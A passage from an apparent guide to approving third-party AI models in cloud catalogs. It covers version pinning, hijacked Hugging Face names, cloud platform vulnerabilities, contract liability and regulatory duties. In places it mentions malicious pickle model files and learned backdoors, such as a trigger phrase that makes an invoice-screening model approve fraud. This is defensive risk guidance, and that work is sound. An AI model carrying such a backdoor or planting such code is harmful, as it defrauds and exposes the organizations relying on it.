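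The deployment template needs a fixed version too. A template sets the serving software, the type of processor, the maximum text length and any quantization, which means storing the weights less precisely to save memory. Microsoft's sample code fixes the model's version but uses the "latest" template, so the same weights could run under different settings after a redeployment, which might slightly affect the answers. Microsoft also patches the serving software automatically, which is another reason to repeat important tests from time to time.

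A Google model identifier may also not specify an exact set of files. Google Cloud gives the example `google/gemma2@gemma-2-9b`, where the part after the @ sign appears to name a size of the Gemma 2 model, not a dated release. Pulumi's example identifier for a Hugging Face model contains only the author and the model name.

A team's own code can specify a commit, a saved state of the repository, when it loads a model from Hugging Face. The commit's identifier is a long string calculated from the repository's contents and history. An attacker who takes over an account name can reuse the model's name but can't, in practice, give different files the identifier of the reviewed commit, so the bank's script would fail instead of loading the attacker's model. The team should use the full identifier rather than a branch or tag name such as `main` or `v1.0`, which an attacker can recreate.

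Saraf and Balassiano recommend specifying a commit. For sensitive or production systems, they also recommend scanning and verifying the repository, then copying it to storage that the organization trusts. The customer would then deploy its own copy and no longer depend on the name, but it would have to watch for later corrections to the model.

### Looking up the publisher

A reviewer should open the model's page on Hugging Face, using the exact name in the catalog entry or script. There are three likely results:

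- The page doesn't exist. The publisher may have deleted its account or only the model, so the reviewer should check whether the account is still there. If it isn't, nobody should deploy the model by that name.
- The page redirects to a different author. The publisher has probably transferred or renamed the model. The reviewer should change the script to the new name and find out whether the old account still exists.
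- The page opens under the expected name. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because it would also open if an attacker had already claimed the name. A commit history that begins after the date of the customer's review would be a strong warning.

The reviewer should repeat this check before each new deployment that fetches files live, and record the date. A running endpoint has already loaded its weights, but it may fetch them again if it restarts or adds a machine to handle more traffic.

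### Checking for automatic updates

A model can also change because the customer has allowed the cloud provider to update it. No attacker is involved, and the new version may well be better, but the organization has not reviewed it.

Microsoft offers three settings for version upgrades in Foundry deployments. With `OnceNewDefaultVersionAvailable`, the deployment moves to a new default version within two weeks of Microsoft making it the default. With `OnceCurrentVersionExpired`, the deployment keeps its version until the retirement date and then moves to the current default. With `NoAutoUpgrade`, the deployment never changes version and stops working when Microsoft retires that version.

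Microsoft's sample code for Managed Compute sets `versionUpgradeOption` to `OnceNewDefaultVersionAvailable`, so a team that copies it will turn on automatic updates without having decided to. The sample also gives the model's exact version number, and a reviewer who looked only at that number might think the version was fixed. A reviewer should search deployment scripts for `versionUpgradeOption`, much as they would for JumpStart's `accept_eula`.

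The Details tab in the Foundry portal shows a running deployment's current model version. The customer can also query the upgrade setting. If the result is null, nobody has set it, and choosing a value explicitly is safer.

Microsoft notes that a new version of an outside developer's model may get a new model ID, which makes the change easier to see. For example, Microsoft retired Meta-Llama-3-70B-Instruct in favour of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Customers can't rely on a new ID to signal a change, because other models keep the same name and change only the version.

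`NoAutoUpgrade` is the best choice where each version needs approval, but if the bank forgot the retirement date, its fraud checks could stop on a working day. Microsoft emails retirement notices to the subscription's owners and contributors, who may not be the people who approved the model or who use it. In its upgrade advice, Microsoft recommends that each production application have a named model owner, a record of retirement dates and a tested fallback. `OnceCurrentVersionExpired` would avoid the outage, but on the retirement date the bank would start using a version that it might never have tested.

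## Counting the risks that the cloud platform adds

A stored copy of the weights protects a customer from changes on Hugging Face, but the customer then depends on the cloud provider's software to keep the copy safe, load it and send each answer to the right person. That software has flaws too, so an approval that lists only the risks a catalog reduces will overstate the benefit.

Four documented cases give some idea of the risks that the cloud platform adds. Three involved Google or AWS libraries that customers install on their own machines. Only one of the four affected catalog models directly. The others affected model files that customers had made or uploaded themselves, though a team that adapts a catalog model may well use the same tools.

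### Misrouted answers on Vertex AI

On 23 September 2025, Google discovered that Vertex AI was sending some answers from third-party models to the wrong recipients. According to Google Cloud's *Security bulletins*, this happened with streaming requests, where the answer arrives in pieces as the model produces it. Some of Google's internal proxies, the servers that pass messages between customers and models, mishandled requests with a particular header, so the answer to one request went out as the answer to a later one on the same connection.

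The fault (CVE-2025-11915) affected Claude, Mistral and AI21 models and all the open models that Google offered as a service, including DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama. It did not affect Google's Gemini models. It also affected some customer-hosted models on public endpoints, but not those on private endpoints or on dedicated endpoints, which are Model Garden's default.

A misrouted answer may expose confidential information belonging to the company that should have received it, and the company that did receive it may act on it. If the invoice-screening model had been streaming its answers through one of these services, the customer's software could have received an "approve" meant for another company's invoice. The answer would have looked normal, so nothing about it would have caused the software to reject it.

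Google fixed the fault for Claude on 26 September and for the last affected models two days later. Customers did not have to do anything. Google published its bulletin on 21 October, four weeks after the discovery. It described the number of misrouted answers as "limited" but did not give a figure or say when the fault began. Google may have contacted the affected customers privately, but it did not mention doing so.

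The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" in GCVE's *HTTP Desynchronisation in Vertex AI for certain third-party models* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database. That assessment concerns deliberate attacks, but here answers were misrouted without any attacker. Of the four cases, this is the only one with public evidence that something went wrong for customers. Google rated the flaw 6.9 out of 10, or medium severity, so a customer who reads only bulletins rated "high" would have missed it.

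### Predictable storage names in Vertex AI Experiments

Vertex AI Experiments helps developers compare versions of a model as they train it. It saves files in a bucket, a storage area on Google's cloud whose name no other bucket can share. The tool used a default name that outsiders could predict and did not check who owned the bucket, so an attacker who created a bucket with that name first could receive another customer's files.

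Google disclosed the flaw (CVE-2026-2473) on 20 February 2026 and rated its severity high. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* for the platform warned that an attacker could, without logging in, steal or alter another customer's models and run code in that customer's environment. Amiad, who works at the security company Focal Security and reported the flaw, explains in *Kicking the Bucket* that the experiment files included pickle files, so an altered one could run code on an engineer's computer. He found the same weakness in two other Google products, and he writes that Google patched all three before anyone exploited them. CISA also put exploitation at "none" three days after the disclosure, according to GCVE's *Bucket Squatting in Vertex AI Experiments leads to RCE and Model Theft* (2026).

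Google told customers that they did not need to act, but this advice is hard to reconcile with where the flaw was. Amiad traced it to Google's Python SDK (software development kit), a library that customers install on their own machines. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2500* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source packages, also lists that library as affected. Google applied the fix to version 1.133.0 and later. It may also have changed its own servers to protect people with older versions, but it did not explain this. Updating the library takes little effort, so a reviewer should ask for the update anyway.

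### A similar flaw in model uploads

*Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) describes a separate flaw in the same library. When a customer uploaded a model, the library chose a predictable bucket name and again did not check who owned the bucket. An attacker could replace the model soon after the upload, and the replacement's hidden code would run on Google's serving machines when the customer deployed the model. Hadad works at Unit 42, the team that demonstrated the reuse of deleted Hugging Face account names.

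The versions he tested, 1.139.0 and 1.140.0, were both newer than the one in which Google fixed the mistake in Experiments. Google had apparently left the same mistake in another part of the library. A customer who updated promptly in February would still have had the upload flaw.

The attacker needed a Google Cloud project and the victim's project ID, which is often public, but did not need access to the victim's account. The attack worked only if the customer had not named a storage bucket for the upload and did not already have the default bucket in that region. A team that had just started using Vertex AI in a new region could easily meet both conditions. In Hadad's test, credentials stolen from the serving machine also gave access to the files of other models deployed in the same Google-managed project.

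Unit 42 reported the flaw on 5 March 2026. Google made the bucket names unpredictable on 31 March and added the ownership check on 15 April in version 1.148.0, which customers had to install themselves. The Hacker News (2026) advised them to look for old copies of the library in notebooks, automated build jobs and training pipelines as well as in production systems. It also reported that Unit 42 had seen no exploitation.

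A security team that relied on CVE listings or Google Cloud's bulletins could easily have missed the need to update and kept a vulnerable version for months. The flaw had no CVE number when Unit 42 published its account on 16 June, and the *Security bulletins* for all Google Cloud products still had no entry for it on 7 August.

The flaw could affect a customer who had downloaded an open model, checked it and uploaded it from their own computer, but it did not affect the copies of models that Google keeps for its catalog. Saraf and Balassiano recommend keeping a trusted copy to avoid hijacked names on Hugging Face. That is still good advice, but a customer who follows it also depends on the upload software.

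### SageMaker's integrity check

ModelBuilder, a tool in the SageMaker Python SDK, prepares model files for deployment on AWS. It checks a signature to make sure nobody has altered the files. AWS's *CVE-2026-8596 & CVE-2026-8597* (2026) disclosed two flaws in this protection on 14 May.

The first flaw (CVE-2026-8596) exposed the secret key that ModelBuilder used to sign files. SageMaker returned the key in readable form to anyone with permission to look up the model's settings. A person who also had permission to change the stored files could alter a model and give it a valid signature. The second flaw (CVE-2026-8597) affected models that ran on the Triton serving software. ModelBuilder's code loaded their files without checking them, so an attacker needed only permission to change the files. Either flaw could let an attacker run code in the container that served the model.

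Unlike in the two Google storage cases, an attacker needed valid credentials for the customer's AWS account. The most likely attackers would be a dishonest employee or contractor, or an outsider with a stolen password. AWS did not say whether anyone had exploited either flaw.

AWS recommends installing the new version of the SDK and rebuilding every model created with an affected version of ModelBuilder, because the old key can remain in a model's settings until it is rebuilt. A reviewer can search those settings for `SAGEMAKER_SERVE_SECRET_KEY`. A team that can't upgrade immediately can recreate the model without that setting and should also limit who can change the stored files.

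AWS defines the affected models by the tool that built them, regardless of where the weights came from, so a team that used ModelBuilder to deploy an open model should check that deployment too.

### Comparable flaws at Microsoft

Microsoft's platform has had serious flaws as well. CIRCL's *Azure AI Foundry Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026), from a database run by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, describes a flaw that Microsoft disclosed on 2 April 2026 and rated 10 out of 10 for severity. Faulty authorization in Azure AI Foundry let an outsider gain extra privileges over a network. The next day, CISA listed the flaw's exploitation status as "none". The public description is too brief to show whether the flaw exposed catalog models.

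In July, Microsoft disclosed a flaw rated 9.9 in the service that runs OpenAI's models on Azure. According to *Azure OpenAI Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability*, Microsoft had already fixed it, nobody had exploited it, and customers did not need to act. Microsoft gave the same assurances in May about another Foundry flaw, rated 8.6. That flaw is less relevant here because it was in agents that customers publish to Microsoft 365, according to Microsoft's *Azure AI Foundry Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026).

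These cases don't show which of the three platforms is safest. Microsoft publishes entries for flaws it has already fixed in order to provide "further transparency", and a company that published fewer entries would look safer even if it weren't.

### Who had to act

The table puts the cases that Google said it had fixed without customers' help first.

| Flaw | Affected versions | Fixed | What customers had to do | Exploitation reported |
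|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted answers on Vertex AI | Google's hosted service, with no version to check | 26 to 28 September 2025 | Nothing | No attack, but some answers reached the wrong recipients |
| Storage names in Vertex AI Experiments | 1.21.0 up to, but not including, 1.133.0 | By 20 February 2026 | Nothing, according to Google; updating the library is still sensible | None |
| Model uploads with the Vertex AI SDK | 1.139.0 and 1.140.0 tested; full fix in 1.148.0 | 31 March and 15 April 2026 | Update to 1.148.0 or later | None seen by Unit 42 |
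| SageMaker's integrity check | 2.199.0 to 2.257.1, and 3.0.0 to 3.7.1 | By 14 May 2026, in 2.257.2 and 3.8.0 | Update, then rebuild models made with ModelBuilder | AWS did not mention any |

How a customer uses a model largely determines which flaws matter. A customer that only sends prompts to a provider-hosted model does not upload or build model files, so the two upload and build flaws would not affect it. But it can't fix a fault like the misrouted answers, and may not find out about it for weeks. A customer that hosts its own models on the platform has more control, but it has to track the libraries on every laptop and build server.

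Official labels don't reliably show who has to act. NVD's *CVE-2025-11915* (2025), from the US government's vulnerability database, labels the misrouting fault "Exclusively Hosted Service", which normally means that only the provider can fix it. The Experiments flaw has the same label, although the fix came in a library that customers install. On the same day as the Experiments bulletin, Google used the phrase for another flaw in that library (CVE-2026-2472), but told customers to update to version 1.131.0 or later. Whatever the label, a reviewer should read each bulletin's instructions and check the installed version.

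### Compared with running one's own serving stack

A customer could avoid all four problems by running models on its own servers, without Google's or AWS's libraries. It would not share proxies with other companies, so it could not receive their answers. But it would have to run and patch its own serving software, which also has flaws.

In October 2023, TorchServe, a program for serving PyTorch models, had flaws that let an attacker take control if its management interface was open to the internet. Google Cloud reported that models deployed on its platform were safe because the platform did not expose that interface. But most ready-made TorchServe containers, including Google's own, left the interface open by default. A customer who ran Google's container elsewhere therefore had to close the interface, restrict where models could come from and upgrade to version 0.8.2.

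An organization that rents machines and installs its own serving software also has to keep the operating system updated, while a customer who calls a provider-hosted model leaves this to the provider. Between 14 March and 14 May 2026, Google Cloud published 15 bulletins about flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most AI servers use. Many concerned the systems that Google supplies for running containers. For one flaw, known as Copy Fail, Google advised customers to update the kernel on all their Linux virtual machines.

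Nobody has a good count of how often customers' own serving systems fail, because a company that leaves an interface open does not have to publish a bulletin about it. The four cloud cases may therefore make catalogs look worse than they are. For a small company with nobody assigned to patch servers, the cloud platform is probably the safer choice. A hospital or bank with an experienced security team might reasonably decide that a stranger receiving one of its answers would be worse than the extra patching.

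Such a customer may not have to leave the platform. The misrouting fault did not affect dedicated endpoints in Model Garden, so deploying an open model to one would have avoided it, and Google would still maintain the serving containers it supplies. The customer would still have to keep the SDK up to date and specify its own storage bucket when uploading a model.

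## Reading the contract for who bears a loss

If a catalog model harms a customer, the contract largely determines whether anyone else pays for the damage. AWS, Microsoft and Google publish standard terms, but large customers often negotiate different ones. A reviewer should therefore first find out which agreement the organization accepted, and a lawyer should check it before anyone relies on the public version.

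Three kinds of clause matter most for a harmful model:

- A warranty is a promise about the quality of a product or service. Cloud providers mostly use their contracts to disclaim warranties.
- A limitation of liability restricts how much one party can recover from the other. It may exclude some types of loss completely and cap the rest.
- An indemnity is a promise to cover the cost of certain claims by outsiders. For example, a photographer might sue a company over an image that a model generated for it.

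### AWS and "Third-Party Content"

AWS (2026) sets out its general terms in a Customer Agreement, last updated on 1 June. The agreement defines "Third-Party Content" as software, data and other material that another company makes available on the AWS site or in conjunction with AWS's services. In its Service Terms, which contain the rules for individual services, AWS (2026) puts third-party models on Bedrock in this category. The general definition seems broad enough to include outside developers' models in JumpStart too.

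The category matters because AWS excludes Third-Party Content from its definition of "Services", so its promises about Services don't cover Claude or Qwen. AWS is the seller of Qwen, but buying a model from AWS doesn't make AWS answerable for the model's quality.

In section 8 of the Customer Agreement, AWS disclaims any warranty that Third-Party Content will be "free of harmful components". A model file that steals access keys is clearly a harmful component. AWS disclaims the same warranty for its own services and software, so the clause isn't a sign that it distrusts the models in its catalog.

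AWS promises "reasonable and appropriate measures" to help customers secure their content against loss or unauthorized access. A customer whose data was stolen would probably try to rely on this promise. But AWS makes it subject to the disclaimer in section 8 and to the customer's own responsibilities, which include configuring the services properly. The promise also concerns the customer's content, and AWS doesn't mention inspecting models.

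Section 9 limits what a customer could recover even if AWS were at fault. It excludes indirect and consequential losses, the value of the customer's content, and lost profits, revenue and customers. It caps everything else at the amount the customer paid in the previous 12 months for the services that gave rise to the liability. A company that spends $5 million a year with AWS, but $120,000 on the service involved, has a cap of $120,000.

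The cap may be even lower for a model that its developer sells through AWS. The cap is based on money paid to AWS for "Services", and Third-Party Content is not a Service, so AWS could argue that payments for Claude don't count. The agreement doesn't settle this, so a customer that spends heavily on such a model has reason to ask AWS.

Under section 7.1, the customer must also cover AWS's losses from outsiders' claims about the customer's use of the services, including activity under its account. If hidden code in a model used the customer's machines to attack another business, and that business sued AWS, AWS could ask the customer to pay. The cap in section 9 does not apply to that payment.

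Customers in the European Union get better terms. AWS's limits on liability don't apply there to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and customers don't have to cover losses that AWS caused through either. British customers contract with the same Luxembourg company, but AWS's terms limit this exception to accounts in the EU.

### Why a published security check is not a warranty

AWS's Customer Agreement makes it difficult for a customer to rely on what AWS has published about its security checks, because the agreement replaces all earlier "representations, understandings, agreements, or communications" on the same subject. A blog post about scanning containers is useful evidence for an approval, but it probably doesn't entitle the customer to compensation if a scan misses something. The same is likely true of an email from AWS support confirming that AWS scanned a model.

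In an agreement with publishers on its online marketplace, Microsoft (2021) wrote that it might scan their products for vulnerabilities before listing them, but that certifying a product did not mean accepting responsibility or liability for it. That version is old and governs Microsoft's relationship with publishers, so a customer shouldn't cite it as a current term.

A customer that wants a scan to be a contractual promise has to get it into the signed agreement. The clause should state which models it covers, what the provider will check, how quickly the provider will report a problem and what the provider will pay if it doesn't do these things.

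AWS can also change its standard terms by posting a new version, and a customer that keeps using the services accepts the change. An approval record should therefore include a dated copy of the terms.

### What the model developer's licence adds

A customer that can't recover its losses from the cloud provider might try to recover them from the model developer. Anthropic's terms for Bedrock, which AWS publishes in a version dated 18 August 2025, show how little this may help if a model is compromised.

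Anthropic provides its services and the model's answers "as is", with no warranty that they are accurate, complete or free of errors. The customer is responsible for deciding whether an answer suits the intended use and whether a person should review it first. The customer must also warn its own users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. If the airline's chatbot had run on Claude under these terms, the airline would have been responsible for the wrong answer about bereavement fares.

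Anthropic's limits on liability closely resemble AWS's. They exclude indirect losses, lost profits and lost data, and cap other liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. They apply to negligence as well as breach of contract, as far as the law allows.

Anthropic does offer an indemnity. If somebody sues the customer, claiming that the customer's paid use of Claude, Claude's training data or Claude's answers violated an intellectual property right, Anthropic will defend the customer and pay the judgment. The cap does not apply to the indemnity. Exceptions include claims that arise from the customer's own data, from changes the customer made, or from combining Claude with technology from elsewhere.

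These terms apply to Claude on Bedrock. AWS also offers a service with a confusingly similar name, Claude Platform on AWS, under Anthropic's general commercial terms. Its customers agree that Anthropic will process their content outside AWS, in a location Anthropic chooses. Approving one service shouldn't count as approving the other.

An open model usually gives the customer even less recourse. Alibaba released Qwen3-32B under Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence that also provides the work "as is" and disclaims liability for damages. The customer has paid Alibaba no fee that could be refunded.

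### Microsoft and "Non-Microsoft Products"

In its Product Terms for Azure, Microsoft classes third-party models in the Foundry catalog as "Non-Microsoft Products" unless they are among the models sold by Azure. It applies the same label to third-party models in Azure Machine Learning's catalog and in Azure Databricks, a data-analysis service. It classes some of its own models as "First-Party Consumption Services", with their own licence terms.

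Microsoft explains what the label means in *For Online Services*, the part of its Product Terms that applies across its online services. Microsoft "assumes no responsibility or liability whatsoever" for a Non-Microsoft Product, and the customer is solely responsible for any it installs or uses. The publisher's licence and privacy terms apply instead of Microsoft's.

Microsoft's terms are stricter than AWS's. AWS disclaims warranties for third-party models and caps its liability, while Microsoft accepts no liability for them at all. If Microsoft's own serving software were at fault, the customer could presumably still bring a claim about the Azure service, subject to the usual limits. The two sides might therefore argue about whether the model or the platform caused the damage.

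Microsoft also says it may include charges for a Non-Microsoft Product on the customer's ordinary bill for convenience, so a charge on an Azure invoice doesn't prove that Microsoft has accepted responsibility for the model. Customers still have to follow Microsoft's code of conduct for AI services when they use these models, even though Microsoft accepts no liability for them.

The limits on Microsoft's liability are in the customer's main agreement, which for many organizations is the Microsoft Customer Agreement. In an undated copy attached to a UK government procurement notice, Microsoft caps its liability at the fees paid in the 12 months before the incident for subscriptions, and at $5,000 for free products. It also excludes liability for indirect losses, lost revenue, lost business information and business interruption. Neither the caps nor the exclusions apply to gross negligence or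 wilful misconduct. Versions for other countries or dates may differ.

That copy also requires the customer to defend Microsoft against some claims, including claims that a Non-Microsoft Product hosted by Microsoft on the customer's behalf infringes someone's intellectual property. A company that deployed an open model from Foundry could therefore have to pay for Microsoft's defence in a copyright case about that model.

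### Models sold by Azure

Customers are in a better position with models that Azure sells directly, because Microsoft treats them as part of its own online services. Microsoft's liability for these models is limited, but the "no responsibility" clause for Non-Microsoft Products doesn't apply.

The warranty is still narrow. In the procurement copy, Microsoft promises only that an online service will meet its service level agreement, which also sets the remedy. Service level agreements typically cover matters such as availability and offer credits when a service falls short. A model can meet an availability commitment while approving every fraudulent invoice that contains an attacker's phrase.

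Some of these models also come with extra terms from their developers. SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), by a licensing consultancy, reported that Microsoft introduced terms of this kind on 1 January. Microsoft publishes them on a separate page, where a reviewer who had read only the main agreement would miss them. They differ a good deal from one developer to the next:

- For Llama models, the customer must indemnify Meta against any outsider's claim related to the customer's use of the model. As SAMexpert points out, that could include Meta's legal costs as well as damages.
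- For Black Forest Labs' image models, the customer must indemnify the developer against a long list of claims. It also gives up its own claims about the models' output and content filtering, including claims it doesn't yet know it has.
- For Mistral models, the developer indemnifies the customer against intellectual property claims, but gives no warranty that the answers will be accurate or reliable.

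Mistral's terms also forbid the customer from bypassing the model's safeguards or "performing any vulnerability, penetration, or similar testing". But Microsoft tells customers to carry out their own risk and safety evaluations of the models it sells. A customer is probably allowed to measure how accurately a Mistral model summarizes complaints, but may not be allowed to try to jailbreak it, even though that is an ordinary part of a safety evaluation. The customer should get written permission before starting.

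### Google's list of indemnified services

Google Cloud publishes a list of the services its generative AI indemnity covers. For the Vertex AI API, the list includes generally available versions of five Google model families: Codey, Gemini, Imagen, PaLM and Veo. It doesn't include Claude, Mistral, Llama or any other outside model in Model Garden. It also omits Gemma, Google's own family of open models.

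The list's "Gemini Enterprise" entry probably does not cover the whole Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, which includes Model Garden, despite the similar name, because a separate entry for the API names individual models. The list still uses the old name Vertex AI, so a customer should ask Google to confirm how the list applies to the renamed platform.

The list shows only which services qualify for the indemnity. Its conditions are in Google's Service Specific Terms, and a customer also needs Google's main cloud agreement and the licence for the model. The reviewer should check in these documents whether Google counts a third-party model as part of its own service, what it warrants, and which fees it uses to calculate any cap. The answers may differ between a partner model that Google offers as a service and an open model that the customer deploys.

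### What the indemnities cover

The cloud providers' AI indemnities described here apply when an outsider claims that a model or its output infringed intellectual property. If a malicious file copies the customer's records, nobody has made such a claim, so the indemnity pays nothing. It also would not help the company whose invoice-screening model approved a fraudulent invoice, because the company has lost its own money. Providers advertise these indemnities prominently, and an approver could easily mistake one for general protection against a bad model.

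Even for copyright claims, the protection has conditions. AWS won't pay if the customer failed to enable the available filters, or if the claim arose because the customer fine-tuned the model. Microsoft's equivalent, the Customer Copyright Commitment, requires customers to leave safety systems on and, for configurable products, to apply a published set of safeguards. It applies only to a "Covered Product", which Microsoft defines in its glossary, so a customer should check that a model sold by Azure qualifies.

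The table shows who promises to defend the customer against intellectual property claims. None of these promises covers losses from a malicious file or a learned backdoor.

| Model | Who defends the customer | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Nova and Titan models | AWS | Only the models and services that AWS lists; no cap |
| Claude on Bedrock | Anthropic | Paid use within Anthropic's terms; no cap |
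| Qwen on Bedrock | Not on AWS's list | Check the model's licence |
| Foundry: models sold by Azure | Microsoft, if the model is a Covered Product | Required safeguards must be in place |
| Foundry: Mistral models sold by Azure | Mistral AI, under its extra terms | Claims about the models themselves |
| Foundry: Non-Microsoft Products | Not Microsoft | Check the developer's terms |
| Model Garden: Gemini, Imagen, Veo, Codey and PaLM | Google | Generally available versions |
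| Model Garden: partner and open models | Not on Google's list | Check the developer's terms |

The AWS entries come from the Service Terms of 11 May 2026. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks contract changes and summarizes them with an AI model, reports that AWS has revised the document several times since. In October, the site reported that AWS had added AWS Elemental Inference, which is an AWS service and not an outside developer's model, to the indemnified list. A reviewer should check the current list before relying on it.

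### A $3 million loss

Suppose a company outside the EU pays AWS $120,000 a year for SageMaker and deploys an open model on it. Code hidden in the model file copies the company's customer records. The company spends $400,000 on investigators and repairs and $600,000 on notifying people and settling their claims. It also loses $2 million in sales when customers leave, bringing its total loss to $3 million.

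The most it could recover from AWS under the standard terms is:

maximum recovery = the smaller of (losses that the contract doesn't exclude) and (fees paid for the service in the previous 12 months)

Section 9 excludes lost revenue and lost customers, which removes the $2 million. AWS might argue that some of the settlements are indirect losses too, but even if the remaining $1 million all counts, the cap limits recovery to $120,000. The company would recover at most 4% of its loss and bear at least $2.88 million itself.

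To get even that much, the company would have to establish that AWS was liable. AWS gave no warranty that the model was safe, so it would need to show that AWS had broken some other obligation. If the company's lawyers put the chance of success at one in four, the claim would be worth about $30,000 on average, and a legal dispute could easily cost more.

The cap also depends on when the attack happens. If the company had paid for only one month, the cap would be about $10,000, or 0.3% of the loss. On the first day, it could be close to zero. This kind of limit protects customers least when they are new to the service and trying an unfamiliar model, which is when a malicious file is most likely to do damage.

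The result would be similar or worse on other routes. If the model were a Non-Microsoft Product in Foundry, Microsoft's terms would allow no recovery for harm the model caused. If Azure sold the model and the fees were the same, the procurement copy of Microsoft's agreement would cap recovery at the same 4%. If the company used Claude on Bedrock, it would recover only 8% of its loss even if it somehow managed to collect $120,000 each from AWS and Anthropic.

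A company in the EU could in principle recover much more from AWS by proving gross negligence, because the liability limits would no longer apply. But open-source scanners miss a substantial share of malicious files, so failing to detect one would probably not count as gross negligence. A provider that knew a model was malicious and left it in the catalog for weeks would have a much weaker defense.

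A customer with enough bargaining power could ask for a higher cap for security incidents, or for a fixed minimum that doesn't depend on past fees. Others may have to rely on insurance. They should ask the insurer in writing whether the policy covers damage from a third-party AI model.

### What financial regulators expect

A contract can divide a loss between the companies that sign it, but it can't change a bank's obligations to its regulator. Financial rules in the EU and the United States leave a bank responsible for work it hands to a technology supplier.

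In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and many other financial firms since January 2025. Under Article 28, a firm that uses outside technology services remains fully responsible at all times for meeting its obligations under DORA and financial services law. If a model from a cloud catalog exposed a bank's customer records, the bank wouldn't be excused because Microsoft or AWS had listed the model.

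Article 28 also requires the firm to assess the risks of the arrangement and investigate the supplier before signing the contract, and to keep a register of its technology contracts. For services that support critical or important functions, the firm needs a plan for leaving the supplier without disrupting its business. Article 30 lists terms the contract must contain, including help from the supplier during an incident and, for those services, rights of access and audit.

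A bank may need an addendum because ordinary online terms may not meet these requirements. It should check whether the addendum covers the model as well as the platform. If the addendum gives audit rights only over AWS's "Services", for example, it may not cover Third-Party Content. The bank could then inspect how AWS runs its data centers but have no right to ask Anthropic or Alibaba how they trained a model.

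In November 2025, European supervisors named AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft among the first "critical" technology suppliers under DORA, which brought them under direct EU oversight. This oversight concerns the suppliers' own resilience. It doesn't certify the models in their catalogs or reduce a bank's duties under Article 28.

In the United States, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued joint guidance on third-party relationships in June 2023. Under this guidance, using a third party doesn't reduce a bank's responsibility to operate safely and comply with the law. It covers planning, due diligence, contract negotiation, monitoring and termination, with closer scrutiny for critical activities. The guidance doesn't have the force of law, but examiners can use it when they review how a bank manages its suppliers.

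The guidance also covers banks with little negotiating power, which includes most banks facing a large cloud provider's standard terms. Such a bank should understand what the contract does not give it and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In the $3 million example, the approval would have to record that the bank might recover 4% or nothing, and explain why the bank went ahead anyway.

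Regulators can amend or replace these rules, and US agencies can withdraw guidance faster than the EU can change a regulation. A bank's compliance team should check the current text of both before citing them in an approval.

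## Assigning the checks that stay with the customer

An approval should state what the customer relies on the cloud provider to do, and name a person for each remaining check. How many checks need to remain depends on how much the customer trusts the provider's vetting, and sensible organizations disagree about how much to trust it.

### How much reliance is reasonable

The argument for relying on the provider is mostly about scale. Microsoft, Google and AWS employ security specialists whom few customers could afford, and they see attacks on a huge number of systems. Microsoft (2026) advertises "over 100 trillion signals a day", although it used that figure to promote a tool that finds flaws in code, not its scans of catalog models. A provider can also fix a problem for everyone at once. Microsoft's *Announcing Foundry Managed Compute* (2026), for example, describes automatic patching of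 running deployments.

Sceptics can point out that Microsoft describes its own security scans only for its "highest-visibility models", while its *Hugging Face* catalog page listed 10,819 models from that hub alone in May 2026. There is also little evidence to check, because providers don't publish file hashes, scan dates or miss rates for individual models. And central vetting can spread a mistake. If Microsoft copied a bad file into its storage, every customer who deployed that entry would get it. A faulty automatic upgrade could also reach many running deployments.

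Each side is right about some of the threats. Customers have good reason to rely on the provider to patch serving software, which is repetitive work that many of them would do late or not at all. They have some reason to rely on it to catch known kinds of malicious file, but almost none to rely on it to catch learned backdoors, which file scans can't detect. The provider also can't judge whether a model suits a customer's task that the provider has never seen.

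Microsoft advises more caution than its advertising suggests. After describing its scans in 2025, it wrote that trust in a model should come partly from intermediaries like itself, but "above all should be rooted in an organization's own trust" in the provider, meaning the company that made the model.

A customer can assess a model's developer in an hour or two by checking whether it is an identifiable organization, how long it has published models, whether it describes its training data and tests, and whether it has answered reports of security problems. If an anonymous account uploaded the model last month, the customer may find no basis for trusting it. The customer should then choose another model, or deploy this one only where it could do little harm.

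Customers keep these duties even when they buy from the cloud provider. For every model in the catalog, including those it sells itself, Microsoft makes customers responsible for obeying the law, reading the model card and related documents, choosing a suitable model, and putting safeguards in place so that their use complies with Microsoft's rules. Google Cloud customers are responsible for controlling access, testing their own applications for vulnerabilities, and watching for security incidents.

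### Who can check and who can contain the damage

The table assigns the five threats. The "host" is whoever runs the weights, which for Claude in Foundry is Anthropic.

| Threat | Provider-hosted model | Customer-hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious model file | Check: the host. Contain: the host. Keep: the host's written answer about scanning, with its date. | Check: the cloud provider, and the customer if it can open the files. Contain: the customer, with network isolation and narrow permissions. Keep: scan report, file hashes, isolation setting. |
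| Learned backdoor | Check: mainly the model developer; the customer can only test answers. Contain: the customer, by limiting what its software does with an answer. Keep: test results and a record of those limits. | Check: the model developer, and anyone with the weights and the skill to run a research detector. Contain: the customer, by limiting what its software does with an answer. Keep: test results, limits, and the reasons for trusting the developer. |
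| Swapped model | Check: the host; the customer can repeat its tests. Contain: the customer, by fixing the version where the service allows it. Keep: exact model ID and test dates. | Check: the customer, by comparing hashes or commits. Contain: the customer, by deploying from a trusted copy. Keep: full model ID, hash or commit, upgrade setting. |
| Vulnerable serving container | Check: the host. Contain: the host. Keep: security bulletins and the date someone last read them. | Check: the cloud provider for its own containers; the customer for the version in use. Contain: both, by patching and by restricting who can reach the endpoint. Keep: container version and update date. |
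| Unsafe or unfit model | Check: the customer. Contain: the customer. Keep: test questions, results and the approver's name. | Check: the customer. Contain: the customer. Keep: test questions, results and the approver's name. |

The customer can limit the damage from a learned backdoor without finding it. For example, the company with the invoice-screening model could require a person to approve any payment above $5,000 and have staff check a random 5% of the smaller ones. A fraudster who sent 20 small invoices would then have about a 64% chance of having at least one checked (1 − 0.95²⁰). These checks work whatever the trigger is, provided the person checking can recognize a false invoice.

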